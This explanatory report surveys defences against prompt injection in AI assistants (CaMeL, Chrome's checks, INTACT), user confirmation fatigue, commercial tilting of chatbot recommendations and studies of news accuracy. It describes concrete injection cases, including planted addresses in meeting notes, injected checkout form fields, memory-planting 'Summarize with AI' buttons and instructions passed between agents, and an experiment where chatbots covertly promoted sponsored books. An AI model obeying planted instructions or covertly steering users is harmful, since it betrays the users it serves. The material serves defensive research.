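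In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in the pattern, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it followed the correct plan.

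The researchers' system, CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, deals with this by tracking where data comes from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks which values came from which others. If the notes are untrusted, so is an address taken from them. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper on checking such programs, explains that labels on each value record its sources and who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter applies a policy to those labels, which might let the assistant email known addresses freely but require the user's approval for any other.

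CaMeL stands for "capabilities for machine learning". Its labels aren't quite capabilities in Hardy's sense, because a policy still has to define what each label permits. But they provide the missing record of where each part of a request came from, and no model has to recognise an attack.

The design could also help with privacy. The privileged model receives only the user's request, so the company that runs it doesn't need to see the user's mail. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model running on the user's own computer might be able to do it.

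### Ana's purchase under CaMeL

If Ana's assistant worked this way, its policies would let it order only from shops she has approved, to her saved address and within her price limit.

1. The privileged model reads her request and a description of the available tools. It writes a program that searches for headphones, opens ten results, collects the name, price and rating from each, picks the best-rated pair under $150 and orders it.
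2. The interpreter runs the program. For each page, the quarantined model fills in the name, the price and the rating.
3. The interpreter labels those values with the site they came from.
4. Before the order, the interpreter checks the shop, the address and the total against the policies.

A review that tells the assistant to look for a password reset code in Ana's mail would have no effect, because the program has no step that opens her mail. Planted text with a new delivery address might deceive the quarantined model, but the policy would reject the address. A false claim that a mediocre pair of headphones has a perfect rating would succeed. The quarantined model would report the rating, the program would pick that pair, and the order would satisfy every policy. Ana would spend no more than $150, but she would get worse headphones than she could have.

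The purchase could also fail without an attacker. The privileged model writes the program before anyone has opened the shop's page, so if the shop requires a choice of colour and the program doesn't allow for it, the order doesn't go through. An ordinary assistant would read the colour menu and pick one.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

AgentDojo, the usual test for such designs, is a set of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks with instructions planted in some of the data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted it so that one agent (a model with tools) divides the work among several specialised agents, and attempted 949 attacks on each model.

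| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL greatly helped the older models, but GPT-5.5 already resisted every attack without it. The paper warns that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune in general, because attackers who adapt have broken every leading model in larger tests. Flash Lite's low rate of successful attacks is probably due to its limited ability. It completed only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks, and a model that fails at the user's tasks often fails at the attacker's too.

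All the attacks that still worked under CaMeL exploited the same gap, which let data from one agent reach another as instructions. In one demonstration, the user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. A line planted in the applicant database was an instruction to email the same data to an outside address. The agents that fetched and summarised the data correctly treated the line as data. But the coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which took the whole request as its user's instruction and sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and no attack succeeded after that.

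CaMeL's main drawback is that assistants using it finish fewer tasks. On a different benchmark of multi-step professional work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *SecureClaw*, which presents a rival system, reports a June 2026 test on AgentDojo in which CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. The rival's designers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison, which may have reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

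Peters-Gill and colleagues also left out the policies. They tested only the separation of planning from reading, which wouldn't have protected Bob's document. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that CaMeL completes half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on. They also found holes in how CaMeL tracks secrets. It can mark a value as secret only when it runs a line that changes the value, so a program can reveal something about a bank balance by skipping a line. Their own system closes such holes, and they have a computer-checked proof of this. In tests it withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does without its policies.

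AI browsers are a harder case than any of these tests, because an assistant that works on web pages normally looks at each page before deciding what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a complete plan for the screen in advance, including what to do if a cookie notice appeared or a click failed. These plans contained about 40 branches on average, against about four for AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57% of the strongest models' performance. An attacker couldn't add a step but could still influence which branch the assistant took. For example, because the plan included closing cookie notices, the assistant could click an advertisement that looked like one and be taken to the attacker's site. Policies that restrict actions such as who may receive an email are little help here, because a click can do almost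 anything.

Researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere accepted this kind of trade-off in 2025. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes their paper, whose patterns explicitly prevent an assistant from "solving arbitrary tasks". This limit is sensible for a company's customer service tool. It would be a much bigger drawback for general assistants, which providers market mainly on their ability to do whatever the user thinks of.

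### Chrome's safeguards

Google wants to keep a general assistant in Chrome, so its planner still reads web pages. In December 2025, Parker described several checks on the planner. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews every action the planner proposes and can veto any that doesn't serve the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the page. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit which sites the assistant can use. Chrome also asks for confirmation before the assistant completes a purchase, signs in with a saved password, or opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks. The planner never sees the password.

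Only some of these checks are fixed rules. The critic is a model, so it can be wrong, though an attacker can't easily write to it. It also gets limited information. If a planted review leads the planner to choose a certain pair of headphones, the critic receives only the proposal to put headphones in the cart, which is what Ana asked for.

Agent Origin Sets have a different weakness. They treat anything that other companies' scripts write directly into a shop's page as the shop's own. Iqbal loaded 1,270 real pages and found that this method missed 58.7% of the elements (such as links, buttons and paragraphs) that third parties had created or changed, including most of the third-party forms and text fields.

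### Showing the model one element at a time

Iqbal's own system, INTACT, starts by correcting that record. Software in the browser notes which script created or changed each element of a page and what the element can do, such as take a click. INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a bare log of the steps so far. The model decides only whether the task needs that element and how to use it. Ordinary code carries out the step if the element allows it, and asks the user first if the element belongs to a third party.

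A note that says "click the other insurer's quote" therefore fails, because the model can act only on the note while reading it, and the note has nothing to click. When the model reaches the link, it can no longer see the note.

Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 pages. The model was told to obey planted instructions, so the test shows what an attacker can do once the assistant has been deceived. On the same pages, a conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, let through 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got past the planner, and each of those could only produce a request for the user's consent.

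When attackers used text to ask the assistant to act on something else on the page, they got past INTACT's planner at most 2.5% of the time. When they put a form into the page itself and asked the assistant to fill it in, the planner complied over 40% of the time. But it never copied the data the attackers wanted, because the model couldn't see that data while it was looking at the form. The conventional planner copied it in 345 of 546 of these form attacks.

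Iqbal also built a checkout page where a payment company's card form has a hidden extra field asking for the names of the items in the cart. The conventional planner filled it in, while INTACT entered only the card details, and only after the user consented.

INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks. This figure counts the 40 tasks for which a judge, the same model that did the planning, found only the conventional plan adequate. The judge couldn't reach a decision on about a third of the plans, and nobody carried them out, so the true rate could be higher. INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a page, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the calls in parallel would cut this to about 12.5 seconds. The price roughly doubled but was still under half a cent per task.

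INTACT couldn't handle all of Ana's errand. Its planner can't compare values from different elements, so it couldn't tell which of two pairs on a page was cheaper. It also covers only one page at a time and assumes that the page's scripts don't tamper with the software that monitors them.

The most important assumption for her is that the site's owner is honest. INTACT trusts whatever the site's server delivers, so it doesn't protect her from a fake shop. Apparently it doesn't protect her from a malicious customer review on a genuine shop either, since the shop's server sends the review with the rest of the page. The review still couldn't make the assistant press a button elsewhere. But if it contained a link, INTACT would treat the link as the shop's own, and the assistant could click it without asking her.

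### Confirmations

All of these designs leave some decisions to the user, so their safety depends on the user's attention. CaMeL asks about an unfamiliar address, Chrome asks about a purchase, and INTACT asks about a third party's button. Meta's rule relies on a person's approval when a task needs all three abilities.

People often approve requests without reading them. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Anthropic's paid testers were developers, yet they refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The CaMeL researchers admit that they expect their own system to cause "user fatigue", in which people who see too many requests start to approve everything. Willison adds that careful people aren't immune. Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher,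 fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was tired from jet lag.

But people don't ignore every warning. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Chrome's users clicked past about 70% of its warnings about a site's security certificate, which were often false alarms, but no more than a quarter of its warnings about malware and phishing. Firefox's users clicked past only a third of its certificate warnings. So the design of a request and people's past experience with it probably matter a good deal.

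By this standard, INTACT's requests are good in that they are rare, but bad in that they would teach users that the right answer is nearly always yes. On pages without an attack, it would have interrupted the user on 112 of the 1,091 tasks. Of those interruptions, 58 were about cookie and privacy dialogs, and another 22 occurred because INTACT mistook a site's own second domain for an unrelated site's. When an attack did get through, the request usually concerned a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form.

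By a rough calculation, about 11% of the attacks would succeed if users refused INTACT's requests as rarely as the developers refused dangerous commands. That is only slightly below the 12.8% that reached the user, so nearly all of the protection would come from the isolation rather than the user. The true figure might be lower, since the developers saw a long series of requests and INTACT's users would see few.

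One answer is to ask users less often. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* lists a user study in which researchers identified what influences people's decisions about an assistant's access to data, then trained a model to predict those decisions. This would spare users many routine questions, but it would also put a model's judgement back into the part of the system that was supposed to work without it. The automatic check in Anthropic's coding assistant has already shown an odd form of this problem. In some of Rehberger's attacks, Willison reports, the check let a malicious program start, then blocked the assistant when it noticed the program and tried to shut it down.

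A confirmation is most useful when it shows the user something they can judge. If Ana sees that her assistant is about to pay $900 to a shop she has never heard of, she will probably stop it, even if she is tired. But she has no basis for judging a request to let "cdn-assets" receive a click.

### The limit of containment

These designs all limit what the assistant does, but none ensures that what it tells Ana is true. OpenAI acknowledges that in Lockdown Mode, a planted instruction in a page or file can still affect the accuracy of an answer. CaMeL does not aim to prevent such attacks, so it can work as designed even when a hostile email makes the assistant give a wrong summary of that email, as long as no private data leaks.

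Ana could use CaMeL's labels to see which site a rating came from, which may help if she knows something about the site, but she couldn't use them to see whether the rating is honest. A policy needs a condition that code can test, such as a price below $150 or an address on a list, and nobody can write such a test for a fair comparison of headphones.

When the assistant makes a purchase, the limits on its actions still limit the damage, because it places the order and the code can cap the price. When it only answers questions, Ana acts on the answer herself, outside any of these systems. If it repeats the false phone number from a fake bank page, the software around it has no action to block, and Ana calls the number and reads her card number to a thief.

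## Who can tilt what an assistant recommends?

Limits on what an assistant can do don't cover its advice, and many people act on that advice. In a July 2026 survey of 2,338 American adults, 57.5% of those who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. The same share said they had decided against a purchase because of what a chatbot told them. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), which cites the survey, cautions that these are people's recollections of all their chatbot use, so they can't show how often a conversation changes what somebody buys.

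Sellers therefore have good reason to compete for Ana's $150. MacWright's example suggests they could do so by using ties with the provider, paying for a mention, or serving the provider's scraper a special page.

### The provider's ties to sellers

OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes how ChatGPT picks products. The model draws on the user's request, any saved notes about them, and the prices and descriptions that shops and data companies supply. It also draws on answers it generated before looking at new search results, which probably favours brands that were already well known when OpenAI trained the model.

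Once Ana selects a pair, ChatGPT ranks the shops that sell it by factors such as price, availability, quality, and whether the shop is the maker or main seller. The first reply usually shows the price from the first shop listed, which may not be the cheapest. If several shops sell the pair, ChatGPT may mark the lowest price in its data.

Some sellers have closer ties to OpenAI than others. Shops that use Shopify's software are connected to ChatGPT automatically, and according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is turning into a shopping platform*, large chains such as Target and Best Buy have connected their catalogues too. The Decoder considered it an open question whether ChatGPT favours connected retailers. Even if it doesn't, they could do better because the model has their current prices and may lack a rival's. Amazon has also invested $15 billion in OpenAI and may raise that to as much as $50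 billion, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*.

Instant Checkout, which ran from September 2025 until March 2026, gave OpenAI a direct interest in what people bought. At launch, OpenAI called the product results "organic and unsponsored" and said its fee didn't affect them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT in a radical shift* (2025). True Future Media's *ChatGPT Merchants*, a marketing blog post, described a narrow exception in which several shops sold the same item and having Instant Checkout was one factor in their ranking. The two accounts are compatible, since the fee could influence which shop made the sale without affecting which product ChatGPT recommended.

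OpenAI's 4% fee was well below the 8–15% that Amazon charges its sellers, according to TechRadar's *What OpenAI’s 4% checkout fee means for the future of commerce*. Even a uniform rate, the kind Altman had defended, gave OpenAI an incentive to recommend more expensive products and participating shops, because it would earn $6 on a $150 purchase, $3.20 on an $80 one, and nothing from a shop that hadn't joined. OpenAI had little opportunity to act on this incentive, because hardly any merchants signed up.

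For now, ChatGPT Wallet gives OpenAI no fee incentive to tilt recommendations. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* reports that OpenAI charges no transaction fee on these purchases, although UA.News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for purchases via AI agents* describes this only as the plan for the initial stage.

At the end of October 2026, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* still promised that ChatGPT selected products independently and that the results were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". By mid-November, OpenAI had removed that promise, leaving only a statement that the results are not ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Product Results May Be Influenced By OpenAI Partnerships* drew attention to the change.

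The deletion doesn't show that partnerships now influence the results. A company might drop such a sentence because it has become false, or because its lawyers can no longer defend every word. Still, a journalist or regulator could have tested the old claim, and the new wording covers only advertising.

### Paying for a place

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription, may see them. The Plus and Pro plans have no ads, so Ana won't see any if she subscribes to one of these to use Wallet. Free users who refuse ads get fewer messages and features.

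ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the ads reached 89 countries and, on 31 August, were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In September OpenAI opened the ads to Amazon's advertisers, according to Hale's *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (2026). Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its ad rules four times between March and August.

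Suppose Ana were on the free plan and asked about headphones. Software separate from the chat model would turn the conversation into search queries and look for matching ads. A second language model would interpret what she wanted and choose candidates for an auction, as Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. OpenAI ranks the ads by both relevance and bid. The advertisers' version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends a starting bid of up to $3–$5 per click. If Ana had left personalisation on, the system could also use her past chats and saved notes. The winning ad would appear under the answer with a label.

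In this design, information flows one way, from the conversation to the ad system. The chat model can't see the ad unless the user chooses to share it, and advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks. OpenAI's promise in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence answers follows from this design.

Outsiders can check only what appears on the screen. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, in *Ads for Agents* (2026), know of one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot. It found that ChatGPT keeps its ads separate from the generated text and below it. This supports the claim about layout and makes it less likely that OpenAI sells sentences inside the answer, but it can't rule out subtler influence. OpenAI earns more when conversations lead to clicks, and it could train its model towards such conversations without any advertiser asking. OpenAI says it puts users' trust ahead of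 revenue, but nobody outside the company can verify this.

A newer product makes the boundary between recommendations and advertising harder to see. According to Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*, sellers can now publish a "business agent" in ChatGPT, a separately labelled chat that speaks for the brand. OpenAI builds the agent from the seller's instructions and product data. Users may reach it through an ordinary recommendation, which is free for the seller, or through a paid placement, and OpenAI intends the agent to be the same in both cases.

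*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that other large providers also commonly label their ads, according to the companies' own documentation. However, Google's ads may appear inside an AI Overview in some markets, and Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to choose ads on its other services. Perplexity tried advertising but dropped it over concerns about trust. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of ads.

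Nobody appears to have caught a large provider secretly taking money for a recommendation, so that part of MacWright's example is still a fear. The lack of a known case is less reassuring because users are not good at noticing paid recommendations.

### What people notice, and what they choose

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested this in January and February 2026 with 2,012 American ebook readers, in five groups of about 400. Each reader chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers marked a fifth of the books as sponsored at random, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

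| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

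A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

Putting sponsored books first, which is roughly what a search engine sells, made little difference on the search page and shifted choices by a few percentage points in the chat. Telling the model to persuade users had a much larger effect. Labels and a warning lowered the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but that difference could be due to chance. A provider that hid the persuasion to avoid detection would sell fewer sponsored books than one that didn't, but still far more than through placement alone.

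The models rarely lied. They wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others and tended to express reservations about its rivals. These reservations were more closely associated with people choosing a sponsored book than any praise was. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the reservations caused the choices. Such reservations would help explain why so few people noticed, since readers can't easily object to a fair-sounding doubt about a book they haven't read.

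The experiment probably overstates what would happen to Ana. The books cost less than $10, participants had one session, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone spending $150 might check more. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, and a real advertiser would pay to reach the people most likely to want its product.

Users can notice a brand in a chatbot's answer without recognising it as an advertisement. In the 179-person experiment by Tang and colleagues, also published as *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands in the answers, but only 35% of all participants felt able to tell which mentions were ads. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a small survey of 48 people in April 2025, in which 64.6% called ads in a model's answers unacceptable and 4.2% called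 them acceptable. Altman's argument that selling rankings would destroy users' trust is therefore plausible, provided that users find out the rankings are sold.

Users can defend against some of this by asking for a comparison table. In a study by Wu and colleagues, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when their instructions nudged them towards the sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens, roughly a sentence or two, removed the effect on every one. A table shows the prices side by side, and users can ask for one out of habit, without suspecting anybody. The exception was a sponsored product that was itself harmful, which a comparison of offers doesn't expose.

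### Disclosure rules and the search page

Advertising rules are based on the assumption that people see an ad and its label together. As Pouryousef and colleagues summarise them, the US Federal Trade Commission requires clear and conspicuous disclosure, and Article 26 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to label each ad, name the party behind it and explain how they chose who would see it.

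These rules suit a page of search results because the search engine usually places the ad and labels it the same way each time. ChatGPT's ads are similar. Each has a label and the advertiser's name, and a menu explains why the user is seeing the ad. Many people still struggle to recognise labelled search ads, but the label at least refers to a specific ad.

An advertising label is much less informative when the recommendation itself is the advertisement. In the ebook experiment, people could learn from the label that someone was promoting a certain book, but not that the same sponsor was the reason for the lukewarm description of the book next to it. The researchers suggest stronger measures, including a mandatory separation between recommending products and promoting them, and independent audits of the instructions that companies give their models. An auditor would have found the persuasion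 in this experiment at once, because the researchers had written it into the model's instructions. A bias that a company had trained into the model would be much harder to find.

### Pages and reviews written for the assistant

MacWright's third channel, a special page for the scraper, works only if a website can tell an AI company's programs from human visitors. Some websites already do. Amazon blocks OpenAI's crawlers, according to Digiday's *Amazon is buying ChatGPT ads while blocking OpenAI crawlers*, and United Airlines has said it will keep agents out of its booking systems. A website that can recognise these programs well enough to block them could also send them a flattering page. Unlike a block, which soon becomes known, that page stays out of people's sight, so the published cases don't show how common the practice is.

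ChatGPT still recommends Amazon's products despite Amazon's blocking, but it gets the discounts and prices from other websites that track deals. Those websites, which neither Amazon nor OpenAI runs, now have some influence over what shoppers hear about Amazon.

A seller may not need a special page to influence what an assistant recommends. ChatGPT summarises reviews from public websites, and OpenAI warns that it doesn't verify them. ChatGPT also generates labels such as "Most popular" from whatever information it has. Controlled experiments that Pouryousef and colleagues cite have found that promotional wording, a product's position in a list and even a "sponsored" tag change which products assistants choose. Training against prompt injection won't help much, because it teaches a model to disregard planted commands, and a fake review that praises the battery contains no commands.

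Saved notes give outsiders a more lasting way to influence recommendations, because ChatGPT takes them into account when it selects products. In February 2026 Microsoft described companies trying to exploit this kind of memory, a practice it called "recommendation poisoning". A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Besides asking for a summary, the request tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the text arrives as the user's own message, it gets around the ranking of instructions that providers train into their models. If it works, the company may have an advantage whenever the user asks about its products, long after the visit. Microsoft documented attempts, so it is unclear how many changed a later recommendation. Ana could delete such a note from her saved memories, but she would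 need a reason to look for it.

### Commissions inside connected tools

The best evidence of undisclosed commercial links comes from companies that supply assistants with tools. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an assistant call an outside company's server and add the reply to its context window. Ana's assistant might use a price comparison service this way. If the links it returns include a code that earns the service a commission on each sale, Ana may never find out.

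In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues contacted every public MCP server they could find. Of the 101,363 that answered without a login, 579, or 0.57%, showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads when the researchers sent test queries. They examined 6,499 of these ads:

- 9.3% had an explicit "sponsored" label.
- 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure that the researchers drew from the American and European rules, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad.
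- 64.9% had links that hid their destination, so an assistant would have to open them to find out which shop it was recommending.

The paid links also depended on the question. Repeating a query gave an ad overlap of 0.94, where 1 means that two replies carried identical ads. Changing only the purpose of the query, for example from a general question to one about buying, lowered the overlap by 0.40, while the disclosure stayed the same. Ana's request to find and buy headphones would therefore bring her assistant different paid links from a question about how headphones work.

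This is closer to hidden payment than anything known about the large providers, but it doesn't show that money changes recommendations. The researchers didn't verify that anybody had been paid, and they studied what servers send to assistants, not what assistants then tell people. Most of the ads they could trace to a server's operator were affiliate links, and an operator may add its code to a product it would have listed anyway. They found only nine servers where the operator had inserted sponsored items, the kind of ad most likely to change what an assistant sees. The total could be higher, because the researchers couldn't examine another 159,724 servers that require a login.

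A label also doesn't guarantee that Ana will know an item is paid, because it reaches the assistant as text in the context window, and the model may leave it out of its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that servers mark each paid item in a separate field, which the assistant's program would show to the user regardless of what the model wrote. A dishonest operator could leave the field empty, but the program could flag any unmarked item whose link contains a commission code.

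## Can users check what the assistant tells them?

Critics who say that Ana can't inspect the assistant's work combine two claims. One is that she couldn't check an answer even if she tried, and the other is that she could but won't. The evidence for the second is strong. The first is true of only part of what an assistant does, because an assistant that has searched the web usually links to some of the pages it used, and Ana can open them.

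Either claim matters more if the answers are often wrong.

### How often the answers are wrong

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists graded 2,709 answers from late May and early June 2025 on accuracy, sourcing and context, and on whether the assistant mixed opinion with fact or added opinions of its own.

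*News Integrity in AI Assistants* found a significant problem in 45% of the assistants' answers about the news. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20%, though people often quote the 45% figure as if it measured how often assistants get the news wrong. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and much of that came from Gemini, which had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. No other assistant had them in more than 24%. The other three had a significant problem of any kind in about 34% of answers on average.

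Some features of the test could have raised or lowered the rates. The broadcasters were grading how other companies' products treated the broadcasters' own journalism, and they want regulators to step in. They also told the assistants to use their material where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it gave the assistants one more instruction to get wrong. On the other hand, Search Engine Journal notes that many broadcasters lifted their usual blocks on assistants for the test.

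The type of question made a large difference. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. People are probably more likely to ask an assistant about the trade war, since a quick search answers the World Cup question.

Newer models do much better on narrow factual questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports in six languages. One question was about the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur. The top four chatbots got more than 90% right, compared with roughly 70–80% for the best systems on similar tests in earlier years. Without answer options, the best systems'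 scores fell by 11–13%.

The results were worse in a third test. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates chatbots, asked four of them more than 3,100 questions about the news. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one verifiable factual error in about 30% of the answers.

The three tests also disagree about which assistant is most reliable.

| Assistant | Significant problem of any kind (EBU and BBC, 2025) | Wrong on multiple choice (Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026) | At least one factual error (Forum AI, 2026) |
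|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 15% (GPT-5) | 9% |
| Gemini | 76% | 4–6% | 25% |
| Claude | Not tested | 10% | 41% |
| Grok | Not tested | 5% | 43% |

ChatGPT made the fewest errors in Forum AI's test, but GPT-5 was the least accurate of the leading models in Suzgun and colleagues' test. The two tests used different model versions and scoring methods. Forum AI counted an answer as faulty if it contained any error, so longer answers had more chances to fail. Gemini 3 Flash, which came first among the multiple-choice results, had also written the questions. Ana couldn't use these figures to pick the most accurate assistant for her purposes.

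### Are they getting better?

The BBC took part in two rounds of the broadcasters' research, between which the share of answers to its own questions with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. When the EBU called for AI rules in July 2026, coverage such as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures, so there is no third result to compare.

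NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has a longer series of tests in which it asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news and counts how often they repeat them. NewsGuard (2025) reported a rate of 35% in September 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a little over 28% for January 2026.

According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the rise happened because AI companies had changed their chatbots to answer questions they used to decline and had given them access to the web. Both changes made the chatbots more useful but also gave them more opportunities to repeat something false. The broadcasters also found chatbots more willing to answer. Refusals fell from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the second, so Ana is less likely to get a refusal that would prompt her to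 look elsewhere.

### An answer in the same tone every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked five chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. It found many of the answers reliable. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* says that no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The problems were mostly old figures, missing caveats and answers that changed from one day to the next.

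TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes several errors. DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the result, 12,210, still includes the people who arrived on 1 August.

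Gemini had calculated that last wrong number itself, so a reader could not catch the mistake by looking for the number in a source. They would have to find the official figures and redo the sum.

Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the real problem is that every answer comes in the same confident tone, whether it is right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened. Users have to decide what to check without the hesitation that, in a person, is often the first sign of doubt. Asking again on another day would have exposed some of these errors, but only to someone who already had doubts.

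### Do the links support the answer?

A link helps users check a claim only if it leads to the page the claim came from and that page supports it. The broadcasters found links that met neither condition. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to Radio France but linked to a video by *The Telegraph* that contained none of it. The Radio France material was a satirical segment, which Gemini had presented as news. Anyone who opened the link would have seen that something was wrong, but not what the real source was.

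Faithfulness to sources is still a weak point. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models were faithful to the documents they were given between 62% and 74% of the time. Forum AI found that Claude had the best average source quality of the four chatbots it tested, yet more than four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that Forum AI also found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain factual errors. Forum AI used its own AI model as the grader, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, so the finding needs confirmation. If it holds, users who trust an answer because its sources look respectable are more likely to be misled.

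Opening the link doesn't always help either. Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of errors to retrieval, where the chatbot found the wrong page or missed the right one. When it had the right page, it almost always took the right answer from it. Chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages reported different details from the Hindi reports. A reader who followed such a link might find the claim there and conclude that the answer was correct.

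Users can't check a claim against its source if they don't know which page the assistant took it from. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Most of what the assistants wrote after a search came from the search results, but a considerable share of the claims came from pages that the assistant had found and not cited.

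Many answers involve no web search. ChatGPT searched in only about 6% of the donated exchanges, though that share is growing. Most of the others were probably requests like rewriting a letter, which don't need a source. But the assistant decides whether to search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3 searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. *Sources of Truth* (2026) audited answers to mental-health questions, where sources clearly matter. It found no citation in 7.3% of answers from consumer products such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, and in 19.8% of answers from the bare models that developers use.

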